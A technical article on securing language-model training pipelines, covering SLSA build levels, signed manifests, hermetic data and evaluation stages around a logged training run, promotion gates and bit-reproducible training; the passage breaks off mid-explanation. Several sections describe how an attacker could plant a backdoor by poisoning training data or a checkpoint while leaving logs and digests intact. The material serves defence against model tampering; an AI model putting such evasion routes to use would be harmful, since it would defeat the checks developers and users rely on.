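# Hybrid training pipelines: hermetic data and evaluation stages around a logged training run

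## Build rules and the stages of a training pipeline

A training pipeline is the chain of programs that turns collected text into a released AI model. Each program reads files that an earlier one wrote, so anyone who can alter a file along the way, or the program that reads it, can alter the model. Ordinary software has the same weakness because people review source code but users run a compiled file, and an attacker can tamper with the software during compilation. The software industry guards against this with build rules, the best known of which are SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). A hybrid pipeline applies rules of this kind, stricter than SLSA's current ones, to the stages before and after training, and only logs the training run itself.

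### From collected text to a released model

Pipelines differ from one developer to the next, but most of those that produce language models go through roughly these stages.

| Stage | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages, PDFs, code repositories, purchased datasets | Raw documents, with a record of source and date |
| Filtering | Raw documents, filter rules, often small classifier models | A cleaned corpus without duplicates, and a mix that sets the share of each source |
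| Tokenization | The corpus and the tokenizer's vocabulary file | Files of tokens, known as shards |
| Packing | Token files, mixing weights, a random seed | Training sequences of fixed length, in a set order |
| Training | Sequences, training code, settings, often an earlier checkpoint | Checkpoints and logs |
| Conversion and quantization | The chosen checkpoint and the conversion code | Weights in the format that serving software needs, often at lower precision |
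| Evaluation | The model, test questions, grading code | Scores and reports |
| Release | Model, tokenizer, reports | A published package and a name that points to it |

Developers measure training data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A tokenizer replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI published together with its data, code and training logs. The paper reports a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. The developers drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool. A mix can leave out some documents and repeat others, so someone who has only the pool does not know what data the model trained on.

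Packing, probably the least familiar stage, turns documents of varying lengths into the fixed-length sequences a model trains on. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn did this for a model with 1.6 billion weights. The loader joins documents into one long stream, puts a separator token after each, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. Random-number generators choose which source supplies the next document and shuffle the documents within each source. In a conventional loader, the resulting order also depends on the number of machines, so the same corpus can reach the model in a different order on a different cluster. In Open-1B, the order depends only on the training seed and the corpus files.

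Training repeats one step many times. The program runs the model on a batch of sequences, measures the error of its predictions, computes the gradient (how the error would change with each weight) and adjusts the weights slightly. At intervals it saves a checkpoint. To resume a run exactly, a developer needs the weights, the state of the optimizer (the routine that updates the weights) and the loader's position in the data. In Open-1B, that position consists of the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the generator that picks sources, and the unfinished window in the packing buffer.

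"Training" in the table is shorthand for a process that can involve many runs, restarts and evaluations. Olmo 3 Think, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the parallel processors that do the arithmetic). About 47 of those days went to the base model, including restarts after crashes. In a middle phase, Ettinger and colleagues did two training runs in parallel, merged models, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints. Post-training, the further training that turns the base model into one that reasons step by step and answers requests, took about 9 days, and they ran each of its stages several times with different settings.

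After training, conversion rewrites the weights for the serving software, and quantization stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory and time. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a quantized model keeps its name although its numerical behaviour has changed. The tokenizer has to stay with the weights because both must use the same vocabulary. Evaluation then produces the scores a developer uses to decide whether to release the model. Its inputs include the chosen tests and pass marks as well as the model.

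### Digests, manifests and attestations

Suppose two people maintain a small spell-checker in a public code repository and build it on a hosted service. In the vocabulary of SLSA they are the *tenant*, the user whose job runs on the platform and whom the platform does not trust. The *control plane* is the part of the service that runs jobs and signs statements about them, out of the tenant's reach. A build then goes as follows:

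1. The maintainers ask for a build and name a version of their source code.
2. The control plane fetches that version, sets up an environment and starts the job.
3. The job does whatever the maintainers wrote into it, which can include downloading more libraries, and produces a file.
4. The control plane issues a *provenance attestation*, a signed statement of what produced the file and from which inputs.

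The attestation has to refer to exactly one file, so it identifies the file by a *digest* rather than a filename, since anyone can put other contents under the same name. A digest is a short number that a hash function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, which the early draft of SLSA's *Requirements* recommended, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different digest, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same digest.

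A user who downloads the spell-checker computes the digest of her copy and looks for it in the attestation. She checks the signature against the service's public key and confirms that the attestation names the repository she expects. If a thief steals the maintainers' upload password and publishes a different file, her check fails because the thief cannot get the service to sign a matching attestation. Something similar happened to Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, when an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that users downloaded from directly.

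The check does not detect a backdoor that the maintainers plant in their own source code. A truthful attestation will identify the repository with the backdoor in it, and SLSA explicitly leaves malicious producers out of its scope. The list of libraries the job downloaded is only "best effort", even at the highest current SLSA level. The job may also supply the digest of its own output, so the control plane can sign a digest it did not compute.

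A *manifest* does for many files what a digest does for one. Let a dataset consist of files $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and let $H$ be the hash function. The manifest lists $H(f_1), \dots, H(f_n)$ in order, and the developer signs the list. A single digest of the whole list,

$$D = H\big(H(f_1)\,\|\,H(f_2)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,H(f_n)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining end to end, then fixes every byte of the dataset and the order of the files. Order is of no great concern to the users of a spell-checker, but a loader that reads files in sequence will build different training windows if someone rearranges them. Developers can treat a checkpoint the same way, since large models come as many files. The digest shows that these are the bytes someone signed earlier. As Cesarano and Monperrus note, it reveals nothing about the process that produced them.

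### The SLSA build levels

The current version of the SLSA specification, v1.2, came out in November 2025 and added a separate track for handling source code (SLSA, 2025). The *Build* track defines levels L0 to L3.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes, such as a build from the wrong version of the source |
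| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

L1 helps a team catch its own errors, but its provenance is trivial to forge. At L2, forging provenance requires a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. This mostly deters people who would risk something by trying, such as employees who could lose their jobs. L3 requires the platform to resist attacks from its own tenants. Each build runs in a fresh environment and cannot alter the memory of a concurrent build or add false entries to a shared cache. The provenance must also record any remote interaction with a running build.

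L3 is meant for attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds. The attacker got into the build platform and left an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build, so a review of the source code would have found nothing. According to SLSA, higher levels make it harder for an attacker to forge provenance and to keep a foothold on the platform, but there is no guarantee that L3 would have stopped this attack.

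An SLSA level also describes only one build, not the history of its inputs. This is deliberate, because requiring every input to reach the same level would force everyone to start with the earliest inputs in the supply chain. In a training pipeline, a converted model at L3 can therefore come from a dataset at L0. To judge the whole chain, a verifier has to check each stage and then how the digests link the stages.

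### Isolated, hermetic, deterministic, reproducible

People use these four words loosely, and much of the disagreement over training pipelines turns on the differences between them.

SLSA L3 requires builds to be *isolated*, meaning free of any outside influence that the build itself did not request. It still permits a build to download whichever version of a library is newest that day, or to run part of its work on a remote machine that the platform does not control.

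The v0.1 draft of SLSA's *Requirements* defined a build as *hermetic* if all its steps, sources and dependencies were declared up front with immutable references, and if the steps ran without network access. An immutable reference always points to the same contents, typically because it includes a digest. In the same sense, a pipeline step is hermetic when it runs only on declared and pinned inputs and no other input can reach it.

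Determinism and reproducibility describe a step's output, whereas isolation and hermeticity concern its inputs. A *deterministic* computation returns the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment. A computation is *reproducible* if someone else can repeat it and get the same bits. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* gives the standard wording, that "any party can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies" from the same source code, build environment and instructions. Donaghy and colleagues also require identical bits across different hardware, whether a CPU and a GPU or two models of GPU. That is the useful standard for training, since an outside verifier will seldom have a cluster identical to the developer's.

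A hermetic program can still be nondeterministic. If it splits its work over several threads, for example, it can write its results in whatever order the threads finish. The documentation for Bazel, a widely used build tool, instead makes determinism part of hermeticity by defining a hermetic build system as one that "always returns the same output" for the same source code and configuration.

There is good evidence that sealing a build's inputs does not guarantee bit-identical output. Nix is a package manager that builds each package in a sandbox with no access to undeclared dependencies. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from Nix's collection as it stood at 17 dates between 2017 and 2023, then compared the results with the files the project had published at the time. More than 99%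 of the packages still built. The share that came out bit-identical was between 69% and 91% depending on the date, with an upward trend. Build dates embedded in the output explained about 15% of the mismatches. If the clock counts as an undeclared input, the sandbox was not fully sealed, but by that standard very few real builds are hermetic. Malka and colleagues consider the figures a success, and for ordinary software they probably are. The mismatches still matter for a security argument, because a verifier cannot tell from the digest alone whether a timestamp or an attacker caused them.

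No current SLSA level requires hermetic builds. The v0.1 draft required isolation at level 3 and hermeticity at level 4, the highest. Level 4 also required reproducible builds unless the producer could justify an exception. SLSA deferred hermetic builds and some other requirements from v1.0, released in 2023, because they were likely to need breaking changes later and the project wanted a small, stable release. SLSA's *Future directions* page now lists pinned dependencies, hermetic builds and reproducible builds as requirements that "may or may not" enter a future Build L4. In late November 2026, its *Current activities* page described work on two other tracks, one for the build environment and one for dependencies, but no work on L4. A developer who promises "SLSA-style hermetic" data preparation is therefore promising something stricter than L3, and an L3 certificate would not show that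 the promise had been kept.

### Why a repeated training run gives different weights

Computers store most real numbers in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round after nearly every operation. The rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in single precision, a common 32-bit format:

$$(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 10^{-6} = 10^{-6}.$$

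Neighbouring single-precision numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart, so on the left, rounding removes the small term when the machine adds it to the large one. On the right, the large terms cancel first, so the small term remains.

When a GPU computes gradients for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, hundreds of processing units each work out a share of the same sum. In the usual fast implementation, each unit adds its share to a common total in memory as soon as it is done. The order in which the units finish, and therefore the order of addition, varies from run to run, which changes the last bits of the total. The next training step then starts from slightly different weights, and the difference compounds over the rest of the run. Someone who repeats the training with the same data, code and settings therefore gets a different checkpoint, and hence a different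 digest, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

A single GPU usually repeats its own matrix multiplications exactly, but results can differ between GPU generations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) traces these differences to software libraries, which pick different routines for each generation, and to the GPUs' matrix units, which round their internal sums differently. Evaluation also runs on GPUs, so even a hermetic evaluation can give different bits on another GPU. Random numbers can also change with the hardware. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences from the same seed.

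Training can be made reproducible, although Cesarano and Monperrus call it "inherently non-reproducible". The company DeepSeek wrote deterministic GPU routines for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B so that outsiders can recompute any step bit for bit. Training is non-reproducible by default, mainly because that is faster. FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation of attention, has a deterministic mode that performs additions in a fixed order, and Qiang and colleagues found that this mode reduces the throughput of the gradient computation by up to 37.9%. They also report that industry increasingly trains deterministically anyway, mostly because it makes faults easier to track down. This kind of determinism lets a developer repeat a run on its own machines, but it doesn't let an outsider with other machines check the result.

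### The logged core and the hybrid design

In the hybrid design, filtering, tokenization, packing, conversion, quantization and evaluation run as hermetic stages on pinned inputs. Collection needs the network, so hermetic treatment can begin only with the snapshot it produces. The training run is the *logged core*. The developer records its events, such as settings, data consumed, restarts, manual changes and checkpoint digests, but does not apply build rules to the run. A *handoff* is the point where one stage's output is stored, and perhaps moved to another machine, before the next stage reads it. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend much the same division under the name "compositional verification", with hash checks for the deterministic segments and, for training, an attestation that the developer followed a specific procedure. If tokenization is reproducible as well as hermetic, anyone with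 the inputs can repeat it and prove that the token files follow from the declared corpus. A training log contains what the logging system recorded, so a verifier who relies on it has to trust whoever ran that system.

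## The case for hermetic outer stages and a logged training run

A developer who logs the training run without making it hermetic has the weakest evidence about the stage that shapes the model most. The practical case for accepting this is that large training runs fit the build model badly, while the stages around them fit it fairly well and take few resources to check. Google has described the difficulty in some detail, after applying build rules to its own software for about a decade before trying to extend them to models.

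### Why training resists build rules

SLSA began as a public version of Binary Authorization for Borg, the internal system that keeps unreviewed or untraceable programs off Google's production machines. In October 2023, Google (2023) proposed SLSA provenance for models as well, partly to help users spot a model trained on bad data. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), then compared training a model to building software. In this comparison, the training framework, model code and datasets correspond to source code and dependencies, and the model corresponds to the finished package.

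Training a model is harder to make hermetic than an ordinary software build. Teams often train through a series of improvised steps that can span several systems and that no central configuration records. Training also needs specialised hardware, which makes the job harder to sandbox. Because runs are long and expensive, many training libraries let staff "sideload" new data or code into a running job. A programmer who finds a mistake in an ordinary build corrects the source and starts again, but someone who finds one six weeks into a training run has good reason to correct it on the spot. A hermetic stage rules out such a correction because the team must declare every input before the stage starts.

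For these reasons, Chaudhuri and colleagues considered the higher SLSA levels particularly hard to reach for models. Google already kept comprehensive logs of who read which data, and it was exploring whether it could extract provenance from them. The white paper compares three ways to record provenance:

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit logging | The libraries that load data and save checkpoints record each use | It misses reads and writes that bypass those libraries |
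| Log harvesting | Storage systems log every file access, and a program works out the lineage afterwards | Low-level file records are hard to match to datasets and models |
| Execution sandbox | The job declares its inputs and outputs, and the sandbox blocks everything else | The organisation has to make every team use it |

Chaudhuri and colleagues call the sandbox the ideal for both training and data preparation. They present log harvesting as a supplement that might reduce the need for sandboxing, and list this as an open question. Their white paper is therefore good evidence that training is hard to seal, but it does not claim that a log is an adequate substitute.

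Google has since worked on both signing and logging. In April 2025, it announced the first stable version of a model-signing library developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). Google recommends signing the model during training and verifying the signature before every later use. It says this lets users trust the model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

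*Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data*, a white paper by Novak, Deutscher and colleagues that Google's *Latest Insights* page dates to September 2025, describes the logging. "Event sensors" send a record of each read and write to central storage. Each record contains the job's identifier, the identifier of the storage it touched, the action, and some privacy and security metadata. Job identifiers mean little by themselves, so programs can also report what they did, such as anonymising a certain dataset. If many teams use one shared system, the graph built from the automatic records may link a model to data it never used, and people then have to add declarations to correct this.

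The same white paper describes a check that runs before training starts. It compares the datasets and planned processing with company policy and requires the training system to declare all its inputs and outputs in advance. Novak and colleagues give cost as the reason, since lineage shows only what has already happened, when the developer has already paid for the run. Google has adopted the half of hermeticity that requires declared inputs, for at least some of its training. The check is meant to make sure teams follow data policy, which is easier than stopping an attacker who controls the job.

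Other developers may not have such logs. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) notes that the logs recording access to data are optional on Google's cloud service. A customer who wants these logs for a training run has to switch them on before it starts.

### Compositional verification

Cesarano and Monperrus give the more principled argument for the split. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in a checkpoint during training, and an auditor repeats the run on clean machines. The auditor's weights will differ from the published ones, but they would have differed even without the backdoor, so the mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. They argue that a verifier who can't check the run by comparing outputs has to rely on an attestation about the process.

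Such an attestation is weaker than a matching hash, so compositional verification uses it only for training and checks hashes for the other stages. If an independent party rebuilds the token files and the converted model and gets identical bits, nobody tampered with either stage. Any unexplained behaviour in the released model must therefore come from the declared inputs or the training run. Cesarano and Monperrus describe what remains unverified as small, explicit and bounded.

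A mismatch in an outer stage means little until the developer has removed harmless differences like those in the Nix rebuilds. "Small" also understates the remainder, because the training run is only one of eight stages but uses most of the computing power and gives the model nearly all its abilities. "Explicit" and "bounded" are easier to defend, since a verifier at least knows which claim must be taken on trust, even if the split only moves that trust to whoever signs the claim.

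### A reference design

Suppose a developer has packed its training data into 1 billion sequences of 16,384 tokens each, or about 16.4 trillion tokens. The sequences are split into 10,000 shards of 100,000 each. At 4 bytes per token, each shard takes up 6.6 GB and the full set 66 TB. One training run reads every sequence once, in order, at 1,000 sequences per step, so it takes 1 million steps and finishes a shard every 100 steps. It saves a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. The developer converts the final checkpoint into one model for serving and produces one evaluation report on that model.

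In the hybrid design, the work would go as follows:

1. Collection ends with a snapshot. The developer hashes the raw documents and signs the manifest.
2. Filtering, tokenization and packing run in turn as hermetic jobs on a build platform. Each job gets the previous stage's manifest, a pinned program and pinned settings. When the job ends, the control plane computes the digests of the output and signs an attestation.
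3. The training job gets the packed data, the training code and the settings. It logs events as it runs. At the end, the training platform signs an attestation with the digests of the log and of the final checkpoint.
4. Conversion runs as a hermetic job on that checkpoint, with a pinned converter and any sample text the quantization method needs.
5. Evaluation runs as a hermetic job on the converted model, with pinned test questions, grading code and pass marks. It writes the report.

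Steps 1 and 2 follow the advice of Chaudhuri and colleagues to store each transformed dataset separately, with its own provenance document and a link to the original. The researchers also say that a high SLSA level requires the program that generates provenance to be out of reach of the person who starts the run. The research team therefore cannot sign the training attestation itself, and the developer needs a shared training service to sign it. Chaudhuri and colleagues observed in 2024 that people simply trusted the evaluator, and they were considering running tests inside protected hardware and signing the scores.

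Abbreviated, and without the filtering and tokenization steps, the attestations might look like this. Each four-character code stands for the start of a digest.

```
A1  PACKING       signer: build platform
    inputs        tokens 5b20   packer 91fa   settings d3c7
    output        data manifest 7c1e  (10,000 shards)

A2  TRAINING      signer: training platform
    inputs        data manifest 7c1e   code 30bd   settings c8a6
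    log           1,000,000 steps, final log hash f29d
    output        checkpoint a613

A3  CONVERSION    signer: build platform
    inputs        checkpoint a613   converter 08e7
    output        model 4dd9

A4  EVALUATION    signer: build platform
    inputs        model 4dd9   test questions b75c   grader 62f0
    output        report 19ab
```

A verifier can start from the report and work backwards. Report 19ab is about model 4dd9, which came from checkpoint a613, which came from a run on data manifest 7c1e. To check the links mechanically, let $\text{in}(A_k)$ and $\text{out}(A_k)$ be the digests that attestation $A_k$ lists as inputs and outputs, and let $R$ be a list of outside inputs that the verifier accepts, such as the converter and the test questions. Every input must be on that list or come from an earlier stage:

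$$\text{in}(A_k) \subseteq R \cup \text{out}(A_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{out}(A_{k-1}).$$

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. An evaluation of checkpoint a613 in place of model 4dd9 would satisfy it, since both come from earlier stages. The verifier also needs a policy that fixes the order of the stages and who may sign for each. In-toto, an open framework for signed statements about supply-chain steps, supports such policies.

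In *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), each attestation contains the hash of the attestations for its inputs, as well as the digests of the input files. Without that hash, someone could later issue a second attestation for the same data manifest, with a different history, and a verifier could not tell which of the two the training job had relied on.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims about integrity, provenance and other properties. A signed manifest makes an integrity claim, that these are the bytes the signer approved. A1, A2 and A3 make provenance claims, that an output came from certain inputs by a certain process. A4 supports a property claim, that the model got a certain score. All these claims hold only "as attested by identity A", in the paper's phrase. For A1 and A3, a verifier can rebuild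 the output instead of relying on the signer's word.

### The training log

The log has to contain enough for an investigator to reconstruct the run's history. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list claims that a developer can attach to a training run, covering data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, and the run's times and outputs. For the example, the log could contain these entries:

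| Event | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start | Digests of the data manifest, code, container image and settings; random seed; hardware and driver versions |
| Each step | Step number, shard and position within it, training error |
| Every 10,000 steps | Digest of the checkpoint |
| Restart | Cause, digest of the checkpoint the job resumed from, position in the data |
| Manual change | Who made it, who approved it, the reason, and the digest of the new code, settings or data |
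| End | The chosen checkpoint and the grounds for choosing it |

The last entry follows Cesarano and Monperrus, who want lineage records to include policy decisions, such as thresholds and promotion criteria, because changing a threshold can change which checkpoint ships even when every training input stays the same. They also point out that nobody can recreate the record of an ordinary training run by running it again, as one can with a build log, so anything the developer failed to record is lost.

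The training run needs a log because engineers make manual changes to it. Suppose an engineer lowers the learning rate at step 612,000 because training has become unstable. A hermetic job would have to stop and restart as a new job with new settings. In the hybrid, the engineer makes the change and the log records the digest of the new settings file. Sideloaded data needs more care. The developer can require new data to go through the hermetic stages first and get its own manifest, so that the log refers to data with a known history.

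Google Cloud notes that a compromised machine or an administrator can change or drop entries in ordinary logs. Its k8s-aibom tool, which records the AI components running on a cluster, therefore lets only one restricted account write records to storage. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) reports that k8s-aibom covers training jobs and evaluation programs, and marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved.

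A hash chain makes later edits detectable. If $e_t$ is the $t$-th entry and $H$ is the hash function, the logging system computes

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, e_t).$$

Altering entry 400,000 later changes every hash from there on, including the final one in attestation A2. The developer should also send $h_t$ to an outside party at intervals, say with each checkpoint, because whoever runs the logging system could otherwise recompute the whole chain before signing A2. Neither measure detects an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

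Google's idea of harvesting data-access logs is useful here because a second log can expose some false entries in the training log. Suppose the training log lists 10,000 shards, and the storage system independently records which files the training job's account opened. If the account opened a file that isn't on the list, the job may have had an undeclared input. If it never opened one of the listed shards, the training log is wrong about that shard. This comparison works only if the job reads from the central store. If the job first copies everything to local disks, the storage log records the copying but not what the job later read.

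### The promotion gate

An attestation is useful only if someone checks it. Tan and colleagues propose a *promotion gate*, a program that examines an artifact and its attestations before the artifact enters a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks the file format, verifies whatever signatures and provenance exist, and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and keeps a record of the decision. In the example, it would stand at four points:

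| Before | The gate checks that |
|---|---|
| Training | A1 carries the build platform's signature and lists approved inputs, and fresh digests of all 10,000 shards match the manifest |
| Conversion | A2 lists manifest 7c1e, the log's hash chain has no gaps, every manual change has an approver, and the checkpoint's digest is a613 |
| Evaluation | A3 lists checkpoint a613 and an approved converter, and the model's digest is 4dd9 |
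| Release | A4 lists model 4dd9 and the required tests, the scores reach the pass marks, and the chain leads back to the approved snapshot |

The file format matters because some weight formats can run code when loaded. Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned checkpoint in such a format from a public site. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The team can then repackage the weights in a safe format or obtain a signature. If the organisation has a test environment, it can load the file there and watch for unexpected network connections. If the file behaves suspiciously, the gate blocks it.

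CoSAI recommends signing a file as soon as possible after it is created and verifying it as close as possible to its use, ideally just before a program loads it from disk into memory. If the gate hashes the shards on Monday and training reads them on Thursday, an attacker could replace a shard during the three days in between.

Developers also have to decide what happens when evidence is missing. Suppose the logging service crashed and the log has no entries for 3,000 steps. A gate that "fails open" lets the checkpoint through, so an attacker could get past it by deleting records. A gate that "fails closed" refuses the checkpoint, and the developer may lose weeks of work to a harmless fault. Novak and colleagues suggest choosing separately for each kind of metadata. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) favours a gate that fails closed. Its evidence records link each measurement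 to the digests of the inputs, the policy and the deployment context, and only a signer authorised by the policy for that check can issue a record. For a gap in a training log, the sensible default seems to be to quarantine the checkpoint and have a person investigate.

A model can pass every gate and still be unsafe. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns more generally against treating signed provenance as proof of safety.

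### Implementations and how far they have been tested

Signing finished models is the most mature part of the design. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. This covers only the link between the publisher and the user, and CoSAI places it at the first of three maturity levels. The second level links the signatures of models and their dependencies. The third adds structured attestations and automatic policy checks, which is roughly what the hybrid needs. In a June 2025 talk, speakers presented an extension of the signing project that records datasets and other files in a single manifest (OpenSSF, 2025).

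Atlas, from Intel Labs, is a working prototype of most of the chain. It runs pipeline code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that shields a computation and signs a measurement of the code it runs. A helper program alongside the pipeline hashes inputs and outputs and sends signed attestations to an append-only log. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning two kinds of small model, BERT and a reranker that sorts search results. Training overhead stayed below 8%, mostly from generating manifests, and verification time grew in proportion to model size, though they call these measurements preliminary. The largest base models they mention have about 2 billion weights, and they list support for attesting GPUs as a difficulty. The results are encouraging for small jobs on few machines but provide little evidence about a run on a thousand GPUs.

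Tan and colleagues have no results yet for their promotion gate. Their four-page position paper describes a plan to test it on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and models with deliberate backdoors. They intend to measure which attacks trigger a check, how much delay the gate adds, and how often it quarantines harmless files. The rate of mistaken quarantines could determine whether anyone uses the gate, since staff tend to find ways around one that stops too much legitimate work.

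The prototype closest to the logged core comes from Dell. In an OpenSSF talk scheduled for October 6, 2026, Sun and Evans (2026) describe an operational pipeline built mainly from existing tools. OpenLineage, an open standard for lineage records, and MLflow, a program for tracking experiments, produce events such as the start of a job or the use of a dataset. Adapters put these events into signed tokens that follow RATS, an internet standard for evidence about the state of a machine. The signatures are useful because most experiment trackers keep unsigned records, as Spoczynski and colleagues note. SLSA provenance and signatures cover the model files. According to the abstract, the system detected unverified and out-of-order stages in an end-to-end evaluation. The abstract gives no figures for overhead, model size or missed attacks, so it shows that the parts work together but not how well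 they would work at scale.

### Cheap checks, fault-finding and training speed

Hashing takes little compute compared with training. If one core hashes 1 GB per second, a reasonable round figure, the example's 66 TB take about 18 core-hours. A hundred cores finish in 11 minutes, provided the storage can deliver 100 GB per second. The list of 10,000 digests takes 320 KB. A verifier worried about one shard can hash it alone in about 7 seconds.

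The time a check takes matters more when expensive machines have to wait for it. *Sentry* (2025) finds that existing tools, which hash on the CPU, add significant overhead for the largest artifacts and do not work with methods that move data directly from storage to GPUs. Hashing on the GPU should help, but OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) described it as a proof of concept still in development.

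Rebuilding a stage takes more compute than hashing its output, but far less than training. Where the pipeline allows it, a verifier could reduce the work by rebuilding only a random sample of the shards. If an attacker altered 100 of the 10,000 shards, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 95%. If the attacker altered only one, the probability would drop to 3%. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an experiment by Carlini and Terzis in which contaminating 0.01% of the training data, equivalent to a single shard in this example, was enough to plant a backdoor in one type of model. Sampling is therefore useful for catching careless or widespread changes, but a full rebuild is better against a targeted attack.

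Easier fault-finding is probably the most useful gain in everyday work. Suppose the developer learns that shard 4,217 contains poisoned text. The manifest fixes the order of the shards, so the developer can see from the log that the model read this one in steps 421,601 to 421,700, and that the last checkpoint before then is from step 420,000. The developer also knows that model 4dd9 and report 19ab came from the affected run. Repair still takes a lot of compute, because retraining from that checkpoint means repeating 580,000 steps. To trace a single web page, the developer would also need an index from documents to shards. Chaudhuri and colleagues left open how detailed such records should be.

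Without recorded links between datasets and models, finding the affected models can be impossible. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5 billion image-text pairs. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus report that nobody could automate this because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. Google argued in 2023 that provenance would similarly show which models need retraining because of a flaw in a training framework. Maruseac (2025), a Google engineer, describes searching combined signatures and provenance to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset before any of them goes into production.

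Finally, the hybrid barely changes the training computation. At 1 KB per step, the example's log totals 1 GB, and a 60-day run would add an entry about every 5 seconds. The developer can also keep using the fastest GPU routines, even nondeterministic ones, though this doesn't benefit developers who already train deterministically.

Checkpoints are the most likely source of delay. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing all of them when a long job runs on shared machines, so that an attacker cannot interrupt the job and make it resume from a corrupted file. Their library left this off by default because large checkpoints take time to process. For a model with 100 billion weights, at 12 bytes per weight including the optimizer's state, a checkpoint is 1.2 TB and takes 12 seconds to hash on a hundred cores. The developer can hash and sign checkpoints in the background while training continues,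 as long as the job never resumes from an unsigned one.

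## The case for verifying the training run as well

Suppose an attacker controls the training job in the reference design. At step 700,000 the attacker adds a few hundred poisoned sequences to the batch, and the log gets its usual entry for shard 7,000. Nobody edits that entry later, so the hash chain stays intact. The training platform signs the final checkpoint, the checkpoint passes the promotion gate, and a hermetic job converts it exactly as declared. Every digest in the chain is correct, even though the checkpoint is backdoored. The storage system's records would expose the extra data only if the job had fetched it from the central store.

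The main objection to the hybrid design is that the training run sets every weight, yet the verifier has only a record of it that the developer's own systems wrote. Donaghy and colleagues, who trained Open-1B, add that statistical checks on the training process can miss a backdoor, since an attacker needs only a few data points to plant one.

A verifier can get better evidence by recomputing training steps, or by asking the developer to train on hardware that signs a measurement of the program. Recomputation also weakens the argument for compositional verification, which assumes that even an honest rerun gives different weights. Where honest reruns match bit for bit, a mismatch is evidence of tampering or error.

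### How Open-1B makes a training step repeatable

Open-1B is the most thorough example of replay so far. Gensyn trained it on 48 GPUs in six machines and published what an outsider needs to recompute any step on a single device, which can be an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a CPU. For this to work, the device has to round every number the way the cluster did.

RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, uses one convention for each operation on all hardware. It adds the terms of every sum in the same order, even where another order would be faster on a particular machine. Hardware can compute $a \times b + c$ with either one rounding or two, and compilers choose between them, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while other processors keep them by default. RepOps treats them as zero on all hardware, because the least capable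 machines can't keep them.

Random numbers need a different kind of generator. An ordinary one keeps an internal state that changes with each draw, so the results depend on how a GPU divides the draws among its parallel units. A *counter-based* generator computes the number at position $i$ directly from the seed and the position,

$$x_i = F(\text{seed}, i),$$

so any machine can compute any draw without knowing who computed the others.

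The order of the data must not depend on the size of the cluster either. Open-1B defines one sequence of training windows, $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$, before dividing any work among GPUs. If there are $R$ GPUs, GPU number $r$ takes window $W_m$ when

$$m \bmod R = r.$$

In the main phase of training, each step used 1,152 windows, so each of the 48 GPUs took 24. With 24 GPUs, each would take 48, and the step would still use the same windows. The batch size has to divide evenly among the GPUs, or some will sit idle. Small software details matter too. The loader derives each data source's seed from a SHA-256 hash of the source's name, because Python's built-in hash gives a different value in each process.

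The GPUs then have to combine their gradients in a fixed order. Let $g_{n,r}$ be the gradient from GPU $r$ of node $n$. Within a node, Open-1B adds the eight gradients in ascending order:

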